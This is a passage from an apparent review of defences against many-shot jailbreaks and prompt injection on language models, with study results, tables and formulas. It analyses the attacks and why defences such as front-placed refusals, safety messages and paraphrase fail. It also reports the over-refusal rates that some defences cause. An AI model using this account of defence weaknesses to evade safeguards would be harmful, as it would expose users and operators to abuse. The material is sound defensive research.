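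They also tried altering the model's activations to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant, but this either had too little effect on the attack or also disrupted normal use of the prompt. Another version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict the invented assistant's bad replies, flattened the curve remarkably well. They abandoned it as too dangerous because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

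### What the training cost

A model that ignored all examples would resist the attack but be much less useful. To check for this, Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model up to 64 examples of strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "evens" and "odds", and no instructions. The trained model did essentially as well as the original, so it could still pick up a different kind of pattern from the one it had learned to resist. This suggests that training can suppress the attack without damaging in-context learning, at least for one simple task on one small model.

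The trained model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless requests that look harmful than the original model did, and slightly more of 200 requests that it should refuse. Its score on a standard test of conversation hardly changed, at 7.73 out of 10 compared with the original's 7.85.

The one clear drawback was in style. When the judges compared replies side by side in long, harmless conversations, they preferred the original model's by more than two to one. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges rated replies one at a time, they found no significant difference in how appropriate the two models' replies were. Ackerman and Panickssery expect a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations to fix the problem.

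### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of training can't explain the disagreement, because the smaller training run changed the slope more. It used four thousand prompts of at most 8,192 tokens each, or less than 33 million tokens in total, which is under a thirtieth of the longest supervised run in the Anthropic study.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up speaker labels, saying that without them the trained model does not generalise beyond its training set. This makes some sense, because a model trained on a single format could learn a narrow rule about that format, while varied labels would force it to learn something about bad examples in general. But their main results don't include a model trained without the labels, and the lack of such labels doesn't obviously explain why Anthropic's exponent did not change on the kind of attack its model was trained against.

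The range of lengths may matter as much. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model on up to 65 demonstrations for insults and 49 for harmful questions, then tested it with up to 48, so the test attacks were no longer than those it had seen in training. Anil and colleagues trained with up to 10 and tested with up to 30, which is a harder test because the resistance has to carry over to longer attacks. But if length were the whole explanation, their curve should have been flat for the first ten demonstrations and steeper afterwards, and they don't report such a bend.

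Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, and with a larger exponent, the same rise in C increases n* by less. With α at 0.6 instead of 0.5, doubling C multiplies n* by about 3 instead of 4. It is unclear whether training can flatten the curve of a much larger model as it did here.

A flatter line is also ambiguous, because the training may have reduced α, raised K or done both. A straight line on these axes has no separate term for the floor, K, and a higher floor makes a curve look shallower when the test covers only a few doublings. In the invented example, adding only a floor of 2 would lower the apparent exponent between 4 and 16 demonstrations from 0.5 to about 0.3. Either change would be an improvement, because Anil and colleagues name these two changes as the ones an effective defence needs, but only a higher K would set a permanent limit.

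### Does the resistance last to the end of the window?

The trained model's curve continued to fall on one of the four test sets, the harmful questions from the same source as its training data. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that failures on that set begin once the average negative log-likelihood per token drops to about 1. The curve would reach that level at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They treated this as safely out of reach because it exceeds the model's context window, which they gave as 8,192 tokens.

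That figure for Llama 3.1's context window seems to be wrong. It matches the window of Llama 3, the previous release. Kim and colleagues filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens in their study of Llama 3.1 and other models, and Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B with as many as 256 demonstrations. If the window is 128,000 tokens, the projected point of failure is only a quarter of the way through it.

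The published numbers allow a rough estimate of when failures would begin. With 48 demonstrations, the logarithm of the trained model's value was 0.03, and it fell by 0.011 with each doubling. It has to fall to 0, the logarithm of 1, before failures begin. That takes 2.7 doublings, or about 320 demonstrations, which is close to the published estimate. Because the curve is so shallow, rounding and the margin of error on the slope could put the answer anywhere from about 180 to about 700. At 125 tokens each, even 700 demonstrations would fit into 128,000 tokens.

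But failures would only begin at this point, and the attack would not yet work reliably. The undefended model gave inappropriate replies to 44% of these requests when its logarithm was −0.11. On the same line, the trained model wouldn't reach −0.11 until it had seen roughly 300,000 demonstrations, hundreds of times more than the window holds. With sanitisation alone, the model's logarithm was −0.06 and it failed only 1% of the time. If these levels carry over to the trained model, a full window would produce only occasional failures.

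Findings about one version of a model may not carry over to the next, since the point at which an attack succeeds can differ between versions. A straight line fitted to short prompts may not hold for long ones either. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that length alone can weaken a Llama model's refusals, and that training on prompts of up to 8,192 tokens may not prevent this. They call for defences designed for long contexts. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might be enough if the resistance does fade. Testing the same trained model with 256 and then 1,000 demonstrations would be an inexpensive way to check whether it fades.

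### Training on conversations

More recent work on training has mostly dealt with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages and the model's own replies help push it to comply. Like the many-shot attack, these attacks rely on the conversation so far, but the attacker does not invent the assistant's replies.

*MUSE* (2025) describes a version of DPO that uses such conversations. Compared with standard DPO, this version lowered attack success rates by up to 24% on three Llama and Qwen models. *TRACE* (2026) instead trains on single requests and replies, with the aim of producing resistance that carries over to longer conversations.

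*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods trained on identical data. Its own method addresses shallow alignment, a weakness in which safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that starts to comply tends to continue. Before replying, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward if its decision in the last turn is correct. A simple rule can check this because the trainers know in advance which conversations are harmful.

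The table gives the average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: safe replies | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Qwen3-8B: safe replies | Qwen3-8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60% | 10% | 46% | 7% |
| Supervised learning | 76% | 14% | 60% | 18% |
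| Standard DPO | 69% | 10% | 80% | 26% |
| MUSE's version of DPO | 67% | 8% | 86% | 20% |
| Decision before reply, rule-based reward | 90% | 20% | 93% | 26% |

The new method was the safest on both models, but it doubled over-refusal on Llama and more than tripled it on Qwen. On a harder test of harmless requests, it refused more than half. Part of the safety gain came from the format rather than the training, since just asking Qwen to assess and decide before replying raised its share of safe replies from 46% to 72%. Even after training, 42% of attacks written by people worked on Llama and 25% worked on Qwen.

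None of the five sets consists of many-shot attacks, so the comparison gives no direct evidence about n*. Chen and colleagues also ran the many-shot attack on models with multi-turn training. On HarmBench, its success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.5% to 25.0% with MUSE and to 28.0% with a similar method called MTSA. Against Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 39.5% to 14.5% with MUSE and to 16.5% with MTSA. So training on one kind of attack gives some protection against another, but far less than the near-complete protection Ackerman and Panickssery got by training on the many-shot attack itself.

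In the tests by Chen and colleagues, MUSE also caused more over-refusal, tripling Llama's rate on XSTest from 9% to 28%. Ma, Liu and colleagues saw the rate fall slightly on the same model when they applied the method to their own data. The difference suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on the number and kind of harmless conversations in the training data.

Chen and colleagues report a single success rate for each trained model, so their results don't show how success changes with the number of demonstrations. The drop from 63.5% to 25.0% could come from a higher C, a smaller α or a higher K, and each would give a different success rate if the attacker doubled the number of demonstrations.

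## Can refusals and warnings placed in the prompt hold against a longer attack?

A business that builds on another company's model usually can't retrain it, but it can add text to every prompt. This text can be demonstrations of refusal (the in-context defence) or a written caution placed before the user's text, after it, or both (a warning defence). The added text acts on the model through the same prompt as the attack, so a defence that works against ten demonstrations of misbehaviour may fail against two hundred.

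### What one or two refusals can do

Wei and colleagues built the in-context defence by having Vicuna, a small open model, refuse harmful requests from AdvBench, then placing one or two of these exchanges at the start of each conversation. Most of their tests used attacks that contain no demonstrations. In one, the attacker finds a string of characters that gets past the safety training of some models and reuses it on another. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewording the request. The table gives the attack success rates on AdvBench.

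| Model | Reused string: no defence | Reused string: two refusals | PAIR: no defence | PAIR: two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 60% | 4% | 59% | 48% |
| Llama 2 | 21% | 0% | 26% | 2% |
| Qwen | 35% | 21% | 43% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

The benefit varied a lot. On Vicuna, two refusals nearly eliminated successful attacks with the reused string but made little difference against PAIR. Two refusals did at least as well as a safety reminder in the system message in all eight comparisons. They helped much less when the attacker could search for a new string with the refusals already in the prompt, lowering the average success rate on the three open models only from 65% to 40%.

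The defence hardly changed the models' scores on standard tests. On a test of conversation marked out of 10, GPT-4 went from 8.89 to 9.24 and Vicuna from 6.68 to 6.59. These tests don't focus on harmless requests that look harmful, though, so the defence could still have made the models refuse more of them.

Wei and colleagues also tested their defence on Vicuna against their own demonstration attack. They put the developer's refusals first in the prompt, followed by the attacker's demonstrations.

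| Refusals | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Two refusals in the prompt nearly eliminated an attack with one demonstration, but an attack with ten demonstrations still succeeded more than half the time. The second refusal added very little to the first.

The paper's mathematics suggests why a fixed number of refusals falls behind. It is a version of the two-speaker account of demonstrations as evidence, with an initial weight of λ on a harmful speaker and 1 − λ on a safe one. Δ is the minimum strength of the evidence in each demonstration, on a logarithmic scale. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of the harmful speaker's, it is enough for the attacker to supply this many demonstrations:

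(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

The same formula applies to a defender who wants to bring the model within ε of the safe speaker, with 1 − λ in place of λ. Safety training makes λ tiny, so ln(1/λ) is large and ln(1/(1 − λ)) is close to zero. Wei and colleagues use this to explain why one or two refusals were enough, while their attack needed ten or more demonstrations.

However, the defender's formula describes a prompt with no attack in it. If the prompt contains n harmful demonstrations and m refusals, and each carries evidence of the same strength Δ, the odds that the harmful speaker is talking are

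(λ / (1 − λ)) × e^(Δ(n − m))

Each refusal therefore cancels one demonstration. In the earlier example with invented odds, about twenty insults made a rude assistant as likely as a polite one. If the defender added two polite replies, the attacker would need about twenty-two insults, which is easy when there is room for hundreds.

### Twenty refusals against 205 demonstrations

Anil and colleagues tested the in-context defence against attacks of 8 to 205 demonstrations. They recorded Claude 2.0 refusing 20 harmful questions, checked the refusals by hand, and placed all 20 exchanges before each attack. At 205 demonstrations, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%.

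The paper's main text says these figures are for requests about deception, but the appendix describes 256 test questions drawn from all four categories of harm. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended success rate for deception with 205 demonstrations was 73% in the main experiment, and 61% is closer to an average of the four categories.

A fall of 7 points is about what you would expect if each refusal cancelled one demonstration. Twenty refusals would then leave 185 of the 205 demonstrations. In the main experiment, success on deception requests rose by 22 points between 128 and 205 demonstrations, and at that rate, going from 205 to 185 would lower it by about 5 points. With 256 questions, the test can't distinguish a fall of 5 points from one of 7.

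Simply subtracting refusals from demonstrations predicts the results less well for shorter attacks. With 32 demonstrations, 20 refusals should leave only 12, and the attack hardly worked on Claude 2.0 with so few. Yet Anil and colleagues describe the reduction in the attack's success as minor at every length they tested. So a refusal at the start of the prompt seems to have less effect than a demonstration that comes later.

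They accept that adding more refusals as the attack grows might work, but consider it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack. It would also be expensive, because matching 205 demonstrations one for one would fill much of the prompt with refusals, and the defender would pay for them on every request, including harmless ones.

### A warning on both sides of the attack

The same experiment also tested a warning defence, with a very different result. A paragraph at the start told Claude 2.0 that the question it was about to receive might be an attempt to trick it into acting against its values, and that it could refuse. It added that the question might also be harmless, so the model should consider the intent carefully. A one-sentence reminder after the user's text told the model to reply only if doing so did not conflict with its principles.

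With this warning, the attack with 205 demonstrations succeeded on 2% of the 256 questions, or about five. The success rate was also low with fewer demonstrations.

In the paper's experiment, the fall from 61% to 2% came from the written warning, with no classifier involved. Readers of Anthropic's announcement of the study could easily conclude that a classifier had caught the attacks, because Anil and colleagues credited the result there to one of a group of methods involving "classification and modification of the prompt". This matters to anyone choosing a defence, because any application builder can add two pieces of text, but a classifier takes data and work to build.

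The experiment did not test the opening paragraph and the closing sentence separately, so it can't show whether the model needed both. Anil and colleagues left to later work the question of how much worse the defence makes the model for ordinary users. They also report only success rates, not the underlying curve, so the warning may have raised the intercept C so far that 205 demonstrations were too few, or it may have made the curve flatter. The result shows only that n*, the number of demonstrations the attack needs, was well above 205 for nearly all of these questions.

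Also, all the questions were harmful. The rude assistant has nothing to refuse, so the defender would need demonstrations of polite answers rather than refusals. A warning about the assistant's principles might also work against insults, since insulting people presumably conflicts with those principles, but none of the studies in this section tested that.

### Reminders and refusals on Llama 3.1

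Another test, in 2025, produced much less encouraging results for defensive text at the start of the prompt. The researchers repeated the 50-request experiment on Llama-3.1-8B described earlier, with three attempts at each request. They added either a self-reminder, which is a line in the system message telling the model to behave safely, or the in-context defence in its original wording.

| Defence | 8 demonstrations | 64 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
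|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 48% | 42% |
| Self-reminder | 0% | 42% | 44% |
| In-context defence | 2% | 48% | 46% |

The table shows that neither defence had a large effect on the longer attacks. Each figure comes from 50 requests, so one request is worth two points. At a success rate near 45%, chance alone would typically move a figure by about seven points in either direction. The reminder's apparent benefit at 64 demonstrations is three requests, and its apparent harm at 128 is one. The table therefore doesn't show that the reminder worked up to 64 demonstrations and then backfired, or that the refusals made the model worse. At 8 demonstrations the attack barely worked even without a defence, so there was little to prevent.

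This is hard to reconcile with the 2% on Claude 2.0 unless something else differed. The difference may be the model, since a warning may have more effect on an assistant that follows instructions more reliably. It may also be the placement, since the reminder for Llama came only at the beginning, in the system message, while the warning for Claude 2.0 also had a sentence after the attack.

### One refusal, placed after the request

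Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that a defender could place the refusals after the conversation instead of before it. Chen and colleagues used this order in their defence, SafeEnd. It adds one exchange, a harmful question and a short refusal, after the user's request. The exchange is the same for every model and attack.

To see how much position mattered, the researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B with the refusal in three different places in the prompt. They used the many-shot attack and one that escalates gradually over several turns.

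| Position of the refusal | HarmBench: many-shot | HarmBench: escalation | AdvBench: many-shot | AdvBench: escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 86.2% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 55.8% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

This is the most direct evidence that position matters, because the refusal and the model stayed the same. The number of refusals seems to matter much less. In the same study, the many-shot attack had success rates of 55.0% on HarmBench and 65.0% on AdvBench against the original in-context defence with ten refusals, only three or four points lower than with one refusal at the start.

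The defence also held as the attack grew. With 32 to 256 demonstrations, the attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B at most about 4% of the time, compared with a peak of 63.5% without the defence. The rate was at most 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Against GPT-4o, the undefended attack succeeded only 10.2% of the time on HarmBench. Ten refusals in the original arrangement lowered this to 9.7%, and one refusal after the request lowered it to 4.5%.

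The doubt raised earlier about the paper's "32-shot" label also applies to its comparison of positions. The defended figures match the upper limits the paper gives for the whole range, so the tables may show the worst result across all attack lengths. That would be a fair way to test a defence, but readers couldn't tell from the paper how long the attack was when the refusal at the start failed.

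The prompts may not have been very long either. A separate table in the paper gives average prompt lengths, including the refusal, of about 2,600 tokens for GPT-4o and 4,400 for DeepSeek-V3, but not the number of demonstrations in those prompts. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts held nearly 70,000 tokens, so the stability seen up to 256 demonstrations may not hold at that length.

Chen and colleagues' explanation, that the refusal reverses a drift in the model's activations, also fits the arrangement poorly. The model processes text from left to right, so a refusal that follows the request can influence only what comes afterwards, not the activations already computed for the request. Their formula for the drift also averages the demonstrations without regard to order, so it doesn't explain why a refusal should work better at the end than at the start.

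### How does a harmless request still get its answer?

Placing another exchange after the request creates a difficulty, because the request is no longer the last thing in the prompt and the most recent example of how to behave is a refusal. If someone asks the polite assistant for advice on buying a guitar, the model reads that question, then an unrelated harmful question and a refusal to answer it.

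Chen and colleagues describe the order of the text but don't explain what leads the model to go back and answer the earlier question. If the defender adds the refusal as a separate turn, the conversation ends with an assistant message. If the defender pastes it into the user's message, the request comes before what looks like a short transcript. A model could react differently to these two prompts.

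Their measurements suggest that the problem is small in practice. On XSTest, over-refusal rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.3% to 19.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. On a second over-refusal test, it rose from 8.0% to 8.4% on Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% on Qwen. Llama's score fell from 78.1 to 77.8 on school mathematics and from 27.0 to 26.8 on a long-document test, far smaller drops than would be expected if the model often answered the wrong question.

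Even so, some of the results look too perfect. With SafeEnd, the attack success rate was exactly 0.0% in all sixteen combinations of four models, two multi-turn attacks and two benchmarks, including one where the undefended rate was 100%. The study's main judge was a program that labels replies safe or unsafe, so it would count the defence as successful if a model responded to the added exchange and ignored the attacker's request. That would still stop the attack, but by a different mechanism from recognising the request as harmful. Reading a sample of the replies would show which happened.

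A defender could also choose refusals to suit each request, by keeping a collection of refused requests on many subjects and adding the ones most similar to the new request. The subject may matter, because Anil and colleagues found that attack demonstrations from one category of harm did not transfer to another. Examples of refusal may have similar limits. But retrieval changes only which refusals the model sees. If the defender still puts them at the front, the same long attack follows them, and Chen and colleagues' single fixed refusal worked across many subjects when it came at the end.

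### The same contest over long documents

In indirect prompt injection, the defender's text also competes with the attacker's. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) tested several defences against such attacks, including text placed before or after the retrieved material. The attacks used planted commands rather than long runs of demonstrations, so the results apply to many-shot attacks only by analogy. They are useful here because the study varied document length while keeping the questions the same.

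The researchers started with 694 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer. They had a language model write more text around the answer, extending the passages to about 4,000 words on average, and then planted the attacks. One defence told the model, before the document, not to follow instructions in it. Another warned the model about malicious content. A third, known as the sandwich defence, repeated the user's question after the document without adding any safety message.

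The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-70B under the strongest attack in the study.

| Defence | Short passages | Long passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| Order not to follow instructions in the document | 61% | 98% |
| Warning about malicious content | 80% | 98% |
| User's question repeated after the document | 16% | 40% |

The repeated question worked far better than the alternatives, but it was less effective in longer documents. The share of questions the model answered correctly also fell, from 80% to 59%.

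Phan and colleagues call this attack adaptive because they designed it with full knowledge of their own defence, a filter. They did not design it with the repeated question in mind, so an attack tailored to that question might do better than 40%.

Length alone doesn't account for the rise. Against five simpler attacks, the repeated question worked slightly better in long passages, with the attacks' average success rate falling from 29% to 25% on the same model. It also improved on the other two models. But results varied by attack. On the 70B model, the success rate rose from 16% to 33% for attacks that faked the boundary between speakers, while it fell from 16% to 4% for plain planted commands. Of the five, the faked boundaries are the most similar to a many-shot attack, which also depends on invented turns.

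The instruction placed before the document was less effective in longer passages, even against the simpler attacks, whose average success rate rose from 43% to 81%. Phan and colleagues say the longer text diluted the instruction.

Their own defence avoids adding instructions. It cuts the document into short passages, represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers that captures its subject), and keeps a group of passages that are relevant to the question and to each other. The score for a group is

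−½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4V

where s is the similarity between the question's vector and the average vector of the group, and V is how widely the group's vectors are spread. A planted command on an unrelated subject lowers the score, so the filter tends to drop it. Under the simpler attacks, this kept the average success rate on the 70B model below 1% at both lengths. Under the attack designed to defeat it, the rate rose from 5% in short passages to 23% in long ones. The filter would be of little use against a malicious user, because it judges relevance by the user's own request.

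Text added at the end of a prompt may work in a simple conversation but can interfere with an application that expects the prompt to end in a particular way. The study also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. The repeated instruction cut the attack's success against the 70B model from 97% to 12%, but the share of runs in which the agent produced a properly formed action fell from 99% to 78%.

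### Distance without opposing examples

As a many-shot attack gets longer, both the number of harmful examples and the distance between the defender's text and the final request increase. To study distance, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, put harmless text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, between a system message and an attack. Their main model was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The attacks were fixed templates without a long series of demonstrations.

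With no filler, a safety message in the system prompt was about as effective as the other defences in the study. It became less effective as the filler grew, and eventually the model resisted the attack less well with the message than without it, given the same filler. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that the message depends on the model's attention, and that it receives a smaller share of that attention as distance increases. Earlier research had found that attention to system messages declines over long conversations.

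Their alternative is to take the defence out of the prompt and build it into the model's computation. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents, mostly advice conversations and stories, based on Anthropic's published constitution, the statement of values it uses for Claude. They then produced a second collection in nearly the same way from a handbook on careful work that said nothing about values. A small set of extra weights, called an adapter, can learn from each collection while the rest of the model stays unchanged. Subtracting the second adapter from the first removes much of what they have in common, such as style and format:

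new weights = old weights + α × (constitution adapter − handbook adapter)

The number α sets the strength, so the operator can strengthen the defence for a suspicious conversation. Neither collection contained harmful requests or jailbreaks. Because the adapter acts on every token, filler can't move it further from the request, and its protection held up as the filler grew. The same was true of a version that altered the activations. System messages helped little against multi-turn attacks, but the combined adapters raised the share of these attacks the model resisted by about 30 percentage points.

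Only someone who controls the model's weights or the machine that runs it can use these adapters. They also increased over-refusal by 10 to 18 points at normal strength, somewhat more than the system messages did, and reduced performance on coding and on calling other programs. Three other small models showed smaller and less consistent benefits. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test a many-shot attack, so hundreds of demonstrations might weaken an adapter's effect even though a long novel does not.

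### Numbers, position and attention

The simplest explanation for the failure of early refusals is that the attacker has more examples than the defender. This accounts for Wei and colleagues' results on Vicuna and roughly for the fall from 61% to 54% on Claude 2.0. It doesn't explain why one refusal at the end did so much better than ten in the original arrangement, or why a system message lost its effect when only a harmless book was added.

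Dilution of attention explains the book better. An attention head's weights add up to one, so anything added to the prompt leaves less for the rest. If 20 refusals and 8 demonstrations received equal attention, the refusals would get 71% of it. With 205 demonstrations, they would get 9%. But if attention were shared equally, a refusal's position would not matter. One refusal among 256 demonstrations would get about 0.4% wherever it was, so SafeEnd should have faded as the attack grew.

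The results make more sense if the model also gives more weight to recent text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each exchange receives 10% less attention than the one after it. A single refusal at the end then gets about 10% of the attention whether it follows 32 demonstrations or 128. A refusal at the start gets about 0.4% with 32 demonstrations and practically none with 128. The real decline must be gentler, because one this steep would also stop the attack from getting stronger after a few dozen demonstrations. The attack on Llama-3.1-8B did level off at roughly that point, but the attack on Claude 2.0 was still getting stronger at 205 demonstrations.

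Position therefore has the best support of the three explanations, and dilution is a likely reason why early text loses its effect. The evidence comes from three different settings: a refusal after a many-shot attack, a question repeated after a document, and a warning on both sides of an attack. In the first two, researchers compared the later text with text at the front, and the later text did much better. The third is consistent with an effect of position but doesn't test it, because Anil and colleagues never tried the two halves of the warning separately.

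Chen and colleagues tried the refusal at the start, in the middle of the attack and after the request, but not between the last demonstration and the request. A refusal there would be almost as close to the reply as one after the request. If it worked equally well, closeness to the reply would explain the benefit. If it didn't, the benefit would depend at least partly on the refusal coming between the request and the reply, which would make the question about harmless requests more pressing.

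None of the three explains why a distant safety message left Qwen3.5-4B worse off than no message. Fading attention should only reduce the message's benefit towards zero. The order placed in front of long documents may also have made things worse, because its 81% is higher than the 76% recorded for the undefended 70B model, although Phan and colleagues don't make it clear that the 81% is for that model. If the effect is real, an opening safety message could do harm in a long conversation, and a builder who relies on one would need to test for this at the lengths customers use.

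This means a defender who can only add text should put some of it after everything the user has written. In an ordinary application, the builder can do this because they assemble the prompt. When the attacker calls the model's API directly, only the company running the model can add text after the attacker's last message.

An attacker can prepare for a defence placed at the end of the prompt, since the SafeEnd paper prints its fixed exchange in full and Anil and colleagues printed their warning too. Neither study reports an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, and Chen and colleagues list more adaptive adversaries as a topic for future work. The nearest evidence is Wei and colleagues' test of refusals at the front, where an attacker who could plan around them still succeeded 40% of the time on average. No one has run the equivalent test on text at the end, so the rates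 of 2% and 4% apply only to attackers who did not know it was there.

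## What does paraphrasing the prompt remove, and what does it leave?

Unlike refusals and warnings, paraphrase and perturbation defences change the attacker's text before the model reads it. A paraphrase defence has a second language model rewrite the text, while a perturbation defence randomly alters its characters or tokens. The best-known versions of both date from 2023, before the many-shot attack, and were designed to stop a different attack.

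In that attack, a program searches for a short suffix, usually gibberish, that makes a model answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. The search takes a lot of computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations to find suffixes of 20 tokens. A suffix found this way depends on its exact tokens, so changing a few of them may stop it from working.

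### Rewriting the request

Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens and gave only the paraphrase to the model under attack. The table shows attack success rates. The last column is for the same harmful requests with no suffix.

| Model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
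| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The paraphrase usually dropped the suffix and kept the request, so Vicuna and Guanaco behaved almost as they would have without the attack. This was a big improvement for Vicuna, which refuses most harmful requests, but less of one for Alpaca, which answers nearly all of them even without the suffix. Alpaca answered slightly fewer harmful requests than it did without the attack because GPT-3.5 sometimes returned an apology instead of a paraphrase.

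The defence also made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow everyday instructions, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may have come from the rewriter occasionally answering an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

Because paraphrasing makes answers worse, Jain and colleagues recommend paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector finds suspicious. After a false alarm, the user would then get a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer. They also suspect that paraphrasing does more damage when the prompt relies on in-context learning, but they did not test this.

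### Breaking up the tokens

Retokenisation, which the same paper tested, keeps the text but changes how it is split into tokens. "Studying" might normally be one token, for example, but it can also be split into "study" and "ing". Software builds tokens by merging small pieces of text into larger ones, and the defence skips a random share of these merges. This was meant to disrupt the suffix while leaving ordinary prompts readable.

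With 40% of the merges skipped, the suffix attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also answered more of the harmful requests that had no suffix, 11% compared with 6% before. Jain and colleagues conclude that safety training works less well on text broken up in unfamiliar ways, and suggest including such text in the training.

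Retokenisation is meant to be milder than paraphrase, but it still lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval score from 54% to 48%. It also increases the number of tokens in a prompt, which matters more as prompts approach the size of the context window.

### SmoothLLM's damaged copies

One damaged prompt may leave the suffix intact by luck. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, reduced that risk by making several damaged copies and taking a vote:

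1. The defence makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which can be a simple program or another model, labels each answer as harmful or harmless.
4. If more than half of the answers are harmful, the defence returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

The method relies on suffixes being fragile. When Robey and colleagues changed 10% of a suffix's characters, the attack's success rate could fall below 1%. They therefore assumed that an attack works if fewer than k characters of its suffix change and fails otherwise, a property they call k-instability.

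Under that assumption, they could calculate how often the defence succeeds. Let p be the probability that a single damaged copy fails to jailbreak the model, which is the probability that at least k of the random changes alter the suffix. The defence succeeds when at least half of the N copies fail to jailbreak the model, and the probability of that is

Σ (from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) of (N choose t) × p^t × (1 − p)^(N − t)

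In the paper's example, the average prompt has 168 characters, of which 95 belong to the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, on average 9 of them in the suffix. If k is 5, p is about 99%. If k is 8, p is about 78%, but a vote among ten copies raises the defence's chance of success to 99%.

Voting helps the defender only when damaging the prompt usually stops the attack, because voting makes the more common result more certain. By the same formula, if each damaged copy has only a 20% chance of stopping the attack, voting across ten copies lowers the chance to 3%.

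Adversarial suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2, and SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1% with eight or more copies of the prompt. Even two copies lowered Vicuna's rate to 14% and Llama 2's to 3%, because a tie between the copies counts as harmless. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence did no better than the ordinary one. However, the researchers had to optimise that attack against a simplified stand-in for SmoothLLM, so a better search might have succeeded more often.

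SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, which rewords the request in ordinary language. It roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Changing a few letters may not destroy a persuasive sentence, and k-instability does not cover such attacks. *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, a 2025 follow-up, offers a probabilistic version of the guarantee, but its analysis still describes the attack as a harmful request followed by a suffix.

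SmoothLLM multiplies the number of tokens the model must process by the number of copies, so ten copies of a 70,000-token prompt come to 700,000 tokens. It also made the models less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

The paper also reports a way to avoid the loss of accuracy by using the damaged copies only for the vote and then answering the original prompt. As printed, the rule answers the original prompt when the vote comes out harmless. But the vote also comes out harmless when the damage has defeated an attacker's suffix, so the rule would pass the attacker's intact prompt to the model. The printed condition may be a mistake, since the paper reports that this version was about as robust as the standard one.

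### Why demonstrations survive

An attack that shows the polite assistant insulting users a hundred times doesn't depend on any particular string. A rewriter can replace every insult with a different one, and the prompt still contains a hundred insults. A more faithful paraphrase preserves the pattern of insults better. Randomly changing characters has a similar limitation, because a rude reply with a tenth of its letters changed is usually still recognisably rude.

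The order of the demonstrations doesn't seem to matter much either. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations in 30 successful many-shot prompts, most of the prompts still worked on Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. A suffix is much more sensitive to its position. When Anil and colleagues combined one with the many-shot attack, it had a strong effect with no demonstrations but a much smaller one in long prompts, perhaps because the search had optimised it for a different position.

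The power law gives a rough idea of what an imperfect rewrite could achieve. Suppose that rewriting makes each demonstration less informative, so that n rewritten demonstrations teach the model as much as f × n originals, where f is between 0 and 1. The curve becomes

C × (f × n)^(−α) + K = (C × f^(−α)) × n^(−α) + K

Paraphrasing that removes a fixed share of what each demonstration teaches raises the intercept and leaves the exponent and the floor unchanged. If it halves the effect of each demonstration, the attacker needs twice as many. To do better, a rewrite would have to remove a larger share as the prompt grew, or remove all of it.

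The earlier result with replaced speaker labels on Claude 2.0 comes close to this. Anil and colleagues changed the labels in three ways and left the questions and insults alone. Only the intercept changed much, in the attacker's favour, perhaps because the model's safety training had used the standard labels.

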